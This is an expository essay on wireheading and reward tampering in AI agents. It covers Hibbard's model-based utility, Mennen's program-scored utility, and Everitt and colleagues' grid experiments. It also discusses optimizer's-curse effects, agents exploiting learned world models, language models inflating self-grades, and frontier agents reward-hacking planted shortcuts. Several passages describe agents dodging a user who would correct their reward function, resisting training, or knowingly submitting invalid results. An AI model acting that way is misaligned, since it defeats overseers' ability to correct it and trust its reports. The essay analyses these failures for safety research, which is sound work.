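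Whether the objection succeeds depends on which model the agent uses to score the future. Suppose the agent with the lamp can make itself permanently certain that the lamp is on. If it does, it will guess "on" forever and be right about half the time.

| What the agent scores | Watch the lamp | Feed itself pictures | Write "on" into the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its later inputs | 0.875 | 1 | 0.5 |
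| The lamp, as its present model predicts it | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The lamp, as its later model will represent it | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1 |

An agent that uses its present model has no reason to edit it. This is the realistic value function applied to beliefs about the lamp. An agent that tries to make its later model show good results will edit the model, just as an agent that scores its inputs will falsify them. The phrase "utility computed from a model" fits the last two rows, so a designer who adopts Hibbard's method still has to choose between them.

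Hibbard's equations exclude the bottom row because they depend on the separation assumption. His result shows that a model-based utility function removes the agent's motive to tamper with its inputs if the agent can't tamper with its predictor, but it doesn't show that the predictor is safe from tampering.

Hibbard (2013) later explains, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, why he doesn't become addicted to methamphetamine. His model of the world predicts that the drug would alter his motives, so that he would stop caring about his health and his wife. He cares about them now, so he counts this as a bad result. An agent that reasoned the same way about its own model would not alter it.

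He accepts that this requires an accurate model, but replies that an agent with an inaccurate one has simpler and more serious problems. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

The reply shows that designers need accurate models anyway, but not that they will notice the errors that matter here. Errors in the part of the model that the utility function uses may have little effect on anything else the agent does. Mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer has an immediate and obvious effect, but an agent that is wrong only about the lamp can still handle pistols, doors and bridges perfectly well, while calculating that its utility is higher than ever.

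### Agents that predict their own calculations

In 2015 Hibbard turned to a different weakness of his original agent, which can't sensibly evaluate improvements to itself. To work out what it would do with a faster computer, it would have to carry out the faster computer's calculations on its current one. He proposed that the agent learn to predict the results of its calculations instead. He compared this to chess programs, where programmers can use the measured relationship between search depth and playing strength to predict how well a deeper-searching program will play before they build it.

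At each step the agent looks back and calculates how well things went after each of its earlier actions. If *t* is the present step and γ the discount factor, the value of having reached step *i* is

Σ γ^(j−i) · u(h_j) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

where the sum runs over the steps *j* from *i* to *t*, and the division compensates for having seen only part of the future. The agent adds these numbers to its history as if they were further observations, and learns a single program that explains both them and its ordinary inputs. It then takes the action for which that program predicts the highest number. It doesn't need to look ahead through possible futures, or to assume that it will remain the same kind of agent.

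This solves the problem of evaluating a faster computer, but it appears to weaken the protection against tampering, because the agent now chooses actions by predicting a number that its own machinery will produce. In Hibbard's equations the history always determines that number, but a physical machine stores it in memory, where the agent might learn to raise it directly, like the robot that edits its stored estimate of expected utility.

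Hibbard's paper is about a related danger, that an agent will change the people whose values it is meant to serve. The agent's utility function simulates people rating a given course of events and combines their ratings. If the agent always uses the values people held just before it acted, it can follow those values as they develop, but it also has an incentive to make people easier to please. If all its calculations use values from a single moment, which the designer's program moves forward from time to time, the agent may have reason to delete the part of the program that makes this update.

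Hibbard keeps the values up to date and adds a penalty. The agent compares how people rate a course of events after an action with how they would have rated the same events before it. If the later rating is higher, the action made people easier to please, and the agent gives it a value of 0. For example, if people would have rated the results of a policy 0.4 before it began but rate them 0.7 afterwards, the policy gets 0, not 0.4.

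He offers three versions of the test. The strictest rejects an action if the difference is positive at any later time. The second rejects it only if the average difference is positive, and the third gives more weight to later differences. Suppose people at first rate the results 0.3 lower than they would have before the action, and then 0.2 higher. The second version accepts the action because the average is below zero. The strictest rejects it because the later difference is positive. The third also rejects it if the later difference counts twice as much as the first, since −0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.1.

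All three versions may reject harmless changes. For example, piano lessons will probably make a person enjoy piano music more, and the strictest test assigns zero value to an agent's action of arranging them. The penalties also apply only to past actions, so the agent has to learn from them which future actions to avoid. Hibbard says it is hard to imagine a proof that the agent would learn this, though it may be possible to estimate the probability.

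### Utility functions tied to particular environments

Hibbard's agent learns one model and then looks for the things it is supposed to care about. Alex Mennen proposed scoring every possible model in advance. In *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, he observes that if the world runs on a program, that program and the agent's actions determine everything that happens. A utility function should therefore take a program and a series of actions, and return a score for how desirable the results are.

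AIXI's formula makes room for this. It sums over all the programs that fit the history, giving each a weight of 2^(−length), and multiplies the weights by the total reward. Mennen moves the reward inside the sum and replaces it with his function U. The agent then chooses actions to maximise

Σ_q U(q, actions) · 2^(−length of q)

where the sum runs over programs *q* that reproduce the agent's inputs so far. Two programs may send the agent identical inputs and still get different utilities. One might contain a clean room, and the other a dirty room with a picture of a clean one in front of the camera.

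Mennen's function scores a whole future, which may be endless, and this can lead an agent to put things off forever. In his example, an agent can send *a* or *b* at each step. If it first sends *b* at step *n*, its utility is 1 − 1/n, and if it never sends *b*, its utility is 0. Sending *b* one step later always gives slightly more utility, so the agent sends *a* forever and gets 0. Mennen excludes such cases by requiring U to be continuous. This means that if the plans in a series match some endless plan for longer and longer, their utilities must approach that endless plan's utility. Wyeth and Hutter later proved that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function on histories, a class they say includes the proposals of Mennen, Hibbard and Orseau.

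A small chance of error can also end the waiting. In a variant from the comments on Mennen's essay, sending *a* forever is worth 1, and sending *c* before the first *b* is worth −1000. An agent that trusts itself completely should send *a* forever. But if it has a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally sending *c* at each step, each further step of waiting lowers its expected utility by about 0.001. After about thirty steps, the gain from waiting one more step is smaller than this loss, so the agent should send *b*.

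Heinisch proved that Mennen's functions express exactly the same preferences as utility functions on histories. A designer can trivially turn a utility function on histories into one of Mennen's by giving every program that same function. To convert one of Mennen's functions into a utility function on histories, the designer gives each history the average utility of the programs that fit it, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot's history leaves it 90 percent sure that the room is clean, worth 10, and 10 percent sure that it is looking at a picture of a clean room, worth 0. A utility function that gives this history 9 will lead to the same choices.

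This equivalence holds only for a fixed predictor. If the designer installs a predictor that assigns the picture a probability of 50 percent, the same history is worth 5. Mennen's function stays the same, but the equivalent function on histories changes because it is calculated using the predictor's probabilities. A designer who wants to replace the predictor without changing the agent's values should therefore specify them in Mennen's form. Hibbard's formula for u(h) also uses the predictor's probabilities, so his u_q corresponds to Mennen's function.

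Heinisch also preferred Mennen's form, but for a technical reason. Converting it into a function on histories requires dividing by a probability that no program can compute exactly. Even if a program can approximate one of Mennen's functions from below, it may not be possible to approximate the converted function that way.

### How much "well-specified" assumes

Heinisch then argued that an agent with a well-specified utility function does not choose to build a delusion box. Suppose an action builds a box in some possible worlds and does something else in others. If the designers have identified all the worlds where it builds a box and given the action no credit there, the agent gains nothing from deluding itself. It will take the action only if it expects enough benefit from the worlds where the action does something useful.

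A well-specified utility function removes the attraction of a delusion box, but the proof does not rule out the agent building one by mistake. Suppose a button has a 90 percent chance of opening a gate, which is worth 10, and a 10 percent chance of switching on a delusion box, which is worth 0. Pressing it has an expected utility of 9, so the agent will press it unless it has a better option, despite the risk of switching on the box.

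The larger difficulty is the assumption that the designers have identified the worlds with boxes. There are infinitely many programs, and no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program ever does a particular thing. Heinisch accepted how much depends on this assumption. She replied to Mennen that his approach solves the problem only if designers can specify which environments contain delusion boxes, and that this restates the original problem. She thought designers would easily forget some of the ways a history could come about. For example, an agent given a high score for rescuing a princess may rescue one in a video game.

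Mennen wasn't sure what she meant. If one program imitates another's communication with the agent while something else happens in the background, his agent considers both programs and scores each on what really happens in it. A world that merely looks good gets a low score, so nobody needs a list of boxes. This is an advantage over a list of forbidden actions, but the approach requires a function that can find a princess, or a clean room, in any program, including programs that represent the world in ways no designer has thought of.

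*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* shows how much work it takes to define a utility function over many universes, even for a very simple goal. It starts with an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. To score other universes as well, the essay fixes a way of encoding histories of the grid as strings of bits, and allows histories that break the Game of Life's rules. The utility function then counts the cells that obey the rules and checks for gliders among them.

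The resulting agent has a new preference for worlds in which many cells obey the Game of Life's rules, which the original agent could take for granted. The designer also has to choose the encoding. The essay argues that this choice hardly matters, because changing it has the same effect as changing the probabilities by at most a bounded factor. That could still reverse a close decision. A glider is also far easier to define than John Smith's health, because it is an exact pattern of a few cells.

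### Models selected for predicting inputs

A commenter on Heinisch's essay raised an objection that applies even if the designers write a perfect function. The commenter accepted that Mennen's proposal works if AIXI is literally true, with an agent of unlimited power outside a computable world. One of the programs in the agent's mixture is then the true one, and the function scores what is really happening. But if the world is at least as complex as the agent, the mixture doesn't contain a simulation of the true world, so the agent applies the function to approximations. It selected these because they predict its inputs well, and nothing ensures that they also get the utility right.

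Suppose an agent cares about a lamp in a locked room that has no effect on anything the agent can observe. A program that leaves out the room predicts the agent's inputs just as well as one that includes it. If describing the room takes 30 extra bits, the longer program starts with about a billionth of the shorter one's weight, and no input will change that ratio.

Hibbard's agent uses only the most probable program, which then contains no lamp to match the description. Mennen's agent also considers programs that contain the lamp. Programs without the lamp give the same utility whatever the agent does about it, so they don't affect its choices. The programs with a lamp differ on which actions switch it on, and by assumption no input will ever distinguish between them. The agent's choices about the lamp therefore depend entirely on the weights it initially gave these programs.

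Few things that people care about are so isolated. Hibbard's agent learned about a variable it couldn't observe because it needed that variable to explain the ones it could. An agent that has to predict what John Smith says, how he moves and whether he turns up for work will probably need some representation of his health. But it may omit details that barely affect its inputs. If a mild pain never changes anything John Smith does, a program that leaves it out is shorter and predicts just as well.

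One solution the commenter mentioned is to assume that a program that approximates the world closely must also get the utility nearly right. This may be true of some goals, such as keeping a bridge standing, where a small error about the bridge usually changes the utility only slightly. It is false of goals that depend on a distinction the inputs hardly reveal, such as whether a patient is asleep or paralysed but awake. For such a goal, a designer could add a sensor that detects the difference, which would make representing it useful for prediction, but the agent might be able to rewrite that input too.

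## Reward tampering and exploited prediction errors in learned systems

A sensor on the patient helps only as long as the agent has no reason to falsify the readings, and the same is true of reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward, and it can often affect the machinery that computes the reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) worked out when such an agent would have a reason to interfere with that machinery.

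### Routes from an action to a reward

A causal influence diagram represents an agent's situation with squares for its decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise and circles for everything else. Arrows lead from causes to effects, and from information to the decisions that can use it. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would increase the reward it observes. It can have an instrumental goal to influence a circle only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions through the circle to a reward. If every chain from the circle to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, its only reason to influence the circle is to make it more informative. The agent may have no such goal even when a chain exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another.

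Reward tampering takes two forms in these diagrams. The agent can change the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward, as rats did when they pressed a button to stimulate their own brains. It can also falsify the information that the program receives, as a self-driving car would if it exploited a GPS fault that made it appear to have arrived. Everitt and colleagues treat reward gaming, in which an agent merely finds a loophole in a badly written reward function, as a separate problem.

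In one example of reward tampering, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. Its designer wants diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user on the grid corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles.

| How the agent scores the future | What the best such agent does |
|---|---|
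| With the reward function in force at each step | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| With its present function, foreseeing how a change would alter its later choices | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| With its present function, ignoring such changes | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |

These are essentially the hedonistic, realistic and ignorant value functions. Everitt and colleagues call the last two *current-reward-function optimisation*, and credit the idea to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine. Neither of these two agents tampers with the tiles. But the realistic agent, whose design stopped the chess player from cheating, here prevents the user from correcting a mistake, while the ignorant agent allows the correction. The ignorant agent has no reason to seek the user out, so the mistake is corrected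 only if the user is on its route. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting people change it.

Designers may decide without noticing whether an agent accounts for later changes to itself. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that two standard learning algorithms differ in this respect. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available in it, and may naturally ignore such changes. Some variants of SARSA, which uses the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally account for them.

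A third design pursues the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. On the grid, this agent predicts that the user would have set the reward function to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. It gains nothing by dodging the user, because its actual behaviour can't affect what would have happened under the other policy. However, the agent now uses its predictor to determine its goal as well as to predict what will happen, so a corrupted predictor would give it the wrong goal.

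### Rewards computed from beliefs

A second grid deals with false inputs. The agent sees only four nearby squares and can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over its camera. A standard agent covers its whole view with these pictures and walks to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's remedy of computing reward from the agent's beliefs. A good predictor keeps track of where the real diamonds are, since the agent may later remove the pictures and see the real diamonds again.

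This makes the predictor a possible target, and the paper analyses that case. It begins with the problem that predictors can store the same belief in different ways. One predictor might store 90 percent confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another might store it as (0.1, 0.9). The reward function uses a fixed rule to turn these numbers into a reward. If the second predictor replaces the first, the agent may start pursuing the opposite goal, even though nothing in the world has changed.

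Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent that foresees this change may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictor, while an agent that ignores the change has no instrumental goal to influence its predictor. Both agents use their present predictor to work out what they will believe after each action. Like the agent that scored the lamp by its present model, they therefore gain nothing from an edit that would only make their later beliefs more pleasant.

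Both conclusions assume that the predictor is private, affecting the world only through the agent's actions. The shopkeeper's face and the climber's nerves violate this assumption. An agent's wish to preserve its predictor can also be harmful, because training changes the predictor. A foresighted agent may therefore have a reason to resist training that would make its forecasts more accurate, unless somebody adjusts the reward function to match. If the reward function misinterprets some of the agent's beliefs, the agent can also earn reward by getting into situations that produce those beliefs, without damaging its predictor.

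This is a direct analysis of predictor tampering, but it is an argument about what would benefit an agent under certain causal assumptions. Everitt and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether agents trained on these principles behave as intended.

### Picking the option that looks best

A predictor that nobody has altered can also mislead an agent. Suppose the robot can choose among ten equally good bridges. It estimates the value of each with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then picks the bridge with the highest estimate.

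The highest of the ten errors is below 1.5 only if all ten are. Each has a 93.3 percent chance of being below 1.5, so the chance that all ten are is 0.933¹⁰, or about 0.5. About half the time, then, the robot overrates the bridge it picks by more than 1.5.

| Options of equal value | Average overrating of the one chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average overrating can't be negative if the estimates are unbiased, whatever the options are worth. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Therefore

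overrating of the chosen option ≥ overrating of the truly best option

The right-hand side averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side averages zero or more. The effect is largest when the options are equally good, and it shrinks when one is clearly better than the rest or when the estimates share their errors. For instance, if the robot has the wrong figure for the wind at all ten bridges, that error raises or lowers every estimate together and doesn't affect which bridge the robot picks.

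The robot can correct for this by treating a high estimate as partly luck. If the true values of bridges vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the errors with a standard deviation of 1, the robot should keep only 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2 of each estimate's distance from the average. A bridge that looks 1.54 better than average is then probably about 0.31 better. An ideal Bayesian agent with the right starting beliefs already makes this correction, so the problem doesn't arise in the standard models. Ben-Haim asks where a real decision maker is supposed to get those starting beliefs.

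The robot hasn't tampered with anything, and its predictor would produce the same estimates under any utility function. But the utility function determines which estimates the robot acts on, and so which errors affect its results. An engineer who tests the predictor on all ten bridges will find an average error of zero, but the bridge the robot crosses will still be worse than predicted. This weakens one of the main benefits of separating the predictor from the utility function, which is that a designer can check the predictor without considering the agent's goal.

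The effect can occur without random error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an analyst fits a straight line to past results for treatments of every strength from 0 to 1. The line fits the records extremely well and is highest at 1, so the analyst chooses 1, where the true benefit is zero. The paper explains that choosing the treatment with the highest predicted benefit moves patients into a part of the range where the model happens to be inaccurate. Checking the model on more records like the old ones wouldn't help, because it is accurate on almost all of them.

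Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. The program used the same test questions in every round. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that were never used for selection. The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

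On average, the selection formula accurately predicted how much the first accepted changes were overstated. With 16 questions, it predicted 9.0 points and the observed figure was 9.1, though it was off by several points for individual tasks. After the first rewrite, most new versions were worse than the one they would replace. Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting changes did no better than the simple rule. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, although a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

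These models modify themselves but can't alter the test that scores the changes. The overstatement comes from keeping whichever version was luckiest on that test.

### Training inside a learned model

Selection has a larger effect when an agent searches through thousands of policies. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early and well-known example in a version of the video game Doom. Monsters shoot fireballs at the player, whose score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. One network compressed each picture into 64 numbers. A second predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A very small controller chose the moves. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the two networks on 10,000 games of random play, then trained the controller entirely on the second network's predictions instead of the actual game.

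In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the imagined monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed. Neither effect occurs in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads to situations far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

They made the model harder to exploit by adding randomness to its predictions, which they controlled with a setting called temperature.

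| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect imagined scores had learned nothing useful. However, the top row is ambiguous evidence of exploitation, because at a temperature of 0.10 the imagined monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it could score highly without learning to exploit the model. Scores also varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 556 around the best real score.

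The controller steered the predictor into situations that the predictor handled badly. It didn't tamper with the predictor, whose weights stayed fixed throughout. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could also see the predictor's internal state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This access made the errors easier to find, but the controller could influence the state only through its ordinary moves.

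*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that such errors are almost unavoidable in principle. It calls a learned model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. If the agent can vary its action probabilities smoothly, every imperfect model is exploitable unless all policies have the same ranking in the model as in the world, or all have the same value in the model. Roughly, if a small change makes a policy better in the world but worse in the model, the original and changed policies are such a pair. No such pair exists only if the same small changes to every policy are improvements in both the model and the world.

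A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before large ones become possible. Let δ be the model's largest error about what happens next, measured as the largest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of any set of next states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε be the tolerance, so that the model and the world may not disagree about two policies by more than ε each. The longest safe planning horizon is

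H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

where the horizon is 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ. With a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01, H is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. Cutting the error to 0.0001 raises H to 101. Planning about ten times as far therefore takes a model a hundred times as accurate. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and most models will do better.

The paper also shows that whenever a false model ranks two policies wrongly, some false reward function would rank them wrongly in the same way even with a perfect model. An observer who saw only the agent's choice between those two policies therefore couldn't tell whether the agent had a bad predictor or a bad utility function. The converse doesn't hold, because some errors in the reward function can't be reproduced by any error in the model.

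### How current systems limit the damage

Training agents on imagined experience is now a leading method. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) describes state-of-the-art systems in which a learned model also scores that experience, so errors about the world and errors about reward can both mislead the agent. The paper shows that, for one common training algorithm, random reward errors that average zero don't bias learning, and the noise they add shrinks as the agent imagines more experience. This result is reassuring about errors that vary from trial to trial, but not about a model that always overrates the same situations.

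The main defence is to keep collecting real experience with the latest policy. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes DayDreamer, which does this on physical robots. If the policy has learned to rely on an error in the model, it will fail in the real world, and the failure becomes training data. Another survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), describes World-VLA-Loop, which does the same for a robot policy that works from video and language. Its designers argue that a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations that a changed policy visits. Dreamer 4, which learns to play Minecraft, builds its model largely from recorded data, so the policy's failures do less to correct the model.

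Engineers can also restrict how the agent uses its model. MOReL, a method cited in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, treats steps where the model's predictions are very uncertain as dead ends, which discourages the agent from taking them. Dream-MPC plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step. On one simulated task, *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards, and suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning are probably why. The test covered three training runs with ten episodes each, so it provides little evidence about harder tasks. The paper also suggests comparing several models, since an error in one may not appear in the others.

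None of these measures makes the model exact. *Physical AI* says that designers still have to evaluate an agent trained in imagination against real or held-out interaction, because a high score in imagination could come from a good policy or a bad model.

### Training a model to predict or to be useful

The systems also differ in what they train the model to do. In another experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, on car racing, the predictive networks never received the reward and learned only to compress and predict pictures. In Doom, the networks also had to predict the player's death, which determines the score. DreamerV3 predicts rewards along with future states.

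*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* discusses the value equivalence principle, which is at the far end. Under this principle, two models are equally good if they lead to the same updates in the agent's value estimates, however differently they represent the world. Suppose the robot's camera shows cracks in the bridge and birds on the river. A model trained to predict pictures has to represent both, but one trained to be useful for decisions can leave out the birds, since they don't affect whether the robot should cross.

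Training on pictures alone can waste a limited model's capacity. Ha and Schmidhuber's model couldn't keep track of the number of monsters, which matters more to the player than most of the picture. But a model trained for its usefulness depends on the utility function. If a robot's owner later wants it to count birds, replacing the utility function won't be enough, because the predictor doesn't represent birds. Such a model may still be exploitable, because the value equivalence principle applies only to the classes of policies and value functions that the designer chooses, and a search may find a policy outside them.

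The agent's behaviour can determine the training data for both kinds of model, so a robot that always takes the detour will learn little about the bridge. Random play was enough for Ha and Schmidhuber's simple games, but they expected harder ones to require an agent that plays well enough to reach new situations. They also suggested rewarding the agent for visiting places where its model predicts badly, whereas Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent is rewarded for predicting well.

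A model trained only on prediction preserves part of the separation assumption, since the same evidence would produce the same model in an agent with different goals. If an engineer trains the model for its usefulness, the agent's goals also influence what the model learns from each piece of evidence, so nobody can specify its forecasts without knowing those goals. This isn't tampering in any ordinary sense, because the designer, not the agent, chose the training rule.

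### Parts that exploit other parts

Stuart Armstrong suggests in *Superintelligence and wireheading* that improving just one part of an agent could lead it to start tampering. He imagines an agent with separate modules that interpret evidence, suggest plans, predict results, assign values and make the final decision. Suppose the decision module's task is to pick the action with the highest value rating, and it becomes very good at predicting those ratings. It might then choose actions that make the value module give high ratings later, or even rewire that module. The agent would behave like a wireheading reward maximiser, although its designer had given it a utility function about the world. Armstrong adds that other modules might manipulate the agent into acquiring more computing resources for their own tasks.

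A commenter asked why anyone would train the decision module to optimize for later ratings. Its job is to make the current decision well, which gives it no incentive to influence future ones. Similarly, the prediction module has to solve its current prediction problem, and a plan to get it more resources would still need the value module's approval. The commenter agreed that modules may work badly together if an engineer replaces one of them, but considered this an ordinary engineering problem.

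The reply seems right for modules trained one decision at a time. Armstrong's worry would apply if an engineer trained the decision module on the total of its ratings over a long period, because raising later ratings would then be part of its task. A milder version of the problem can arise even if no module has goals of its own. If the planning module improves and suggests ten plans instead of four, the value of the chosen plan may be overstated by 1.54 standard deviations instead of 1.03, because a wider search finds more of the other modules' mistakes.

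A planner may also have a reason to interfere with the routine that trains it. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* considers an agent with a learned model of the world, learned desires, and a routine that adjusts those desires whenever reward differs from what the agent expected. The planner pursues its desires, not the reward. Suppose it has learned to want sweets and already predicts the resulting reward correctly. If it later discovers that a certain signal in its memory produces the same reward, the routine has no error to correct, so the planner needn't start wanting the signal. But a planner that understands the routine may sabotage it to keep its present desires. The essay gives the example of a person who doesn't want their brain to gradually make them stop loving their children.

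This planner would tamper with the process that sets its goals, but not with its world model, which it needs to find sweets.

### Language models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting tested how training responds when a model controls its own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, they trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. There were three conditions:

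| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Each run lasted 500 rounds. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was only about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. The models were therefore overconfident about summaries even when their grades didn't determine the reward, and letting the grades determine it added about 0.37. For film reviews, inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75 percent of the answers right.

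Africa and Ting also prove that a reward maximiser should behave this way. If one action always yields the maximum reward of 1 and honest work yields at most *r*, the first action is better by at least 1 − *r*, however much the agent values the future. The experimental result is therefore not surprising. In the Selfgrade condition, the reward doesn't depend on the answer at all, so training pushes the model towards printing high grades and gives it little incentive to improve its answers. The model needn't understand that it is manipulating anything. The comparison with the Honest condition is more informative because it separates ordinary overconfidence from the effect of the reward. Africa and Ting caution that they tested only two small models on three tasks, and they don't report how many times they repeated each run.

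The experiment is about reward tampering, but it also resembles corrupting a forecast, because a self-grade is a prediction of how good the answer is. In the Honest condition, the designers could compare that prediction with the external score. Once the grade becomes the reward, training favours high predictions over accurate ones, as the hedonistic rule does. The experiment doesn't establish whether the model's internal estimate of its work also changed. The model may have kept a realistic estimate and learned to print a different number.

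Larger models exploit flaws in how people score them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven frontier agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and judged 57.1 percent of the runs to be reward hacking. Telling the agents to consider whether their results were valid lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. The 57.1 percent figure is not an estimate of how often agents hack rewards in ordinary work, because the designers put a shortcut in every task and used only three kinds. It also measures gaming rather than tampering, because the agents exploited flaws in the tasks and did not need to change how the score was computed.

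Neither Africa and Ting's models nor Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had an action that could rewrite a predictor. An engineer could test the effect of such an action by giving the Doom controller a move that changes the weights of the network that predicts the game. A controller trained inside that network would probably learn to edit it so that the monsters never fired, because the edited network would generate the rest of the imagined game, giving a score of 2,100. A planner that used an unedited copy of the network to predict what would happen in the real game after the edit would predict that the fireballs would keep coming, so it would have no reason to make the edit.

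## What it means to say that such an agent has a particular utility function

If the Doom controller edited its predictor to forecast that the monsters would never fire, it would stop dodging fireballs in the real game. A controller whose utility function didn't penalize being hit wouldn't dodge them either. Someone who saw only the moves couldn't tell whether the controller had a false forecast or an unusual goal, so they couldn't identify its utility function.

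### Two explanations of the same choices

Two robots are deciding whether to cross a bridge.

| Robot | Safe: probability × utility | Unsafe: probability × utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odds | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × (-4) = -2 | 3 |
| Optimistic | 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 | 0.2 × (-10) = -2 | 3 |

The optimistic robot expects a safe bridge more often but gains less from it. Suppose its utilities for every other action differ from the other robot's in the same proportions, being 0.625 times as large if the bridge is safe and 2.5 times as large if it isn't. The two robots then agree on the score of each action, so they always make the same choices.

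Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general recipe. Write p(s) for the probability of state *s*, and choose any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero. Then define

uₛ(x) = [p(s) / q(s)] · u(x)

Since q(s) · uₛ(x) = p(s) · u(x), the new pair gives the same expected utilities as the old one.

An altered predictor can therefore produce exactly the same behavior as altered values. If somebody changes the even-odds robot's forecast to 0.8 and leaves its utilities alone, it behaves as if it had kept the forecast of 0.5 and changed its utilities to 16 and -1.6. Watching the robot learn doesn't reveal which was changed. Suppose both robots in the table take a quick look that misses half of all unsafe bridges, and see nothing wrong. By Bayes' rule, crossing is now worth 5.33 to the even-odds robot and 4.44 to the optimistic one. The even-odds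 robot's score is 1.2 times the optimistic robot's for crossing and for every other action, so the two still agree about what to do.

A robot that gives a probability of exactly 1 to the bridge being safe makes the same choices as one that thinks the bridge may well be unsafe but doesn't care what happens if it is. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) gives a human example, in which a political expert believes that a certain candidate will win but considers this such a disaster that no prize would comfort her. She won't bet on him, so her bets suggest that she thinks he can't win.

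### State-dependent utility

A utility function is state-dependent if the value of an outcome depends on the state in which the agent receives it. Robert Aumann gave the best-known example in a letter to Savage. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and she wants to infer his opinion of her chances from his bets.

Some kinds of state-dependence show up in behaviour. Suppose money is worth its face value to Mr Smith if his wife lives, but only the square root of that if she dies. He thinks the operation has a 0.5 chance of failing and that she has a 0.1 chance of recovering within a week. For a prize of 100, he prefers to bet on the quick recovery, because that bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. For a prize of 9, he prefers to bet on failure, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, compared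 with 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for the quick recovery. This violates Savage's axiom that the size of the prize shouldn't affect which event someone prefers to bet on.

Proportional changes like those between the two robots break none of Savage's axioms. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, concludes that Savage's probabilities are unique only under the convention that utility doesn't vary with the state, and that this convention has no consequences for choice. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane add in *State-dependent utilities* that even someone who accepts the convention has to decide which outcomes count as constant.

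Currencies illustrate the problem. Suppose a trader is indifferent between winning 100 francs if it rains and 100 francs if it stays dry, and a franc will be worth one mark if it rains and half a mark if it stays dry. She is therefore indifferent between winning 100 marks if it rains and 50 marks if it stays dry. An economist who treats the value of francs as constant infers that the probability of rain is 1/2, while one who treats the value of marks as constant infers that it is 1/3.

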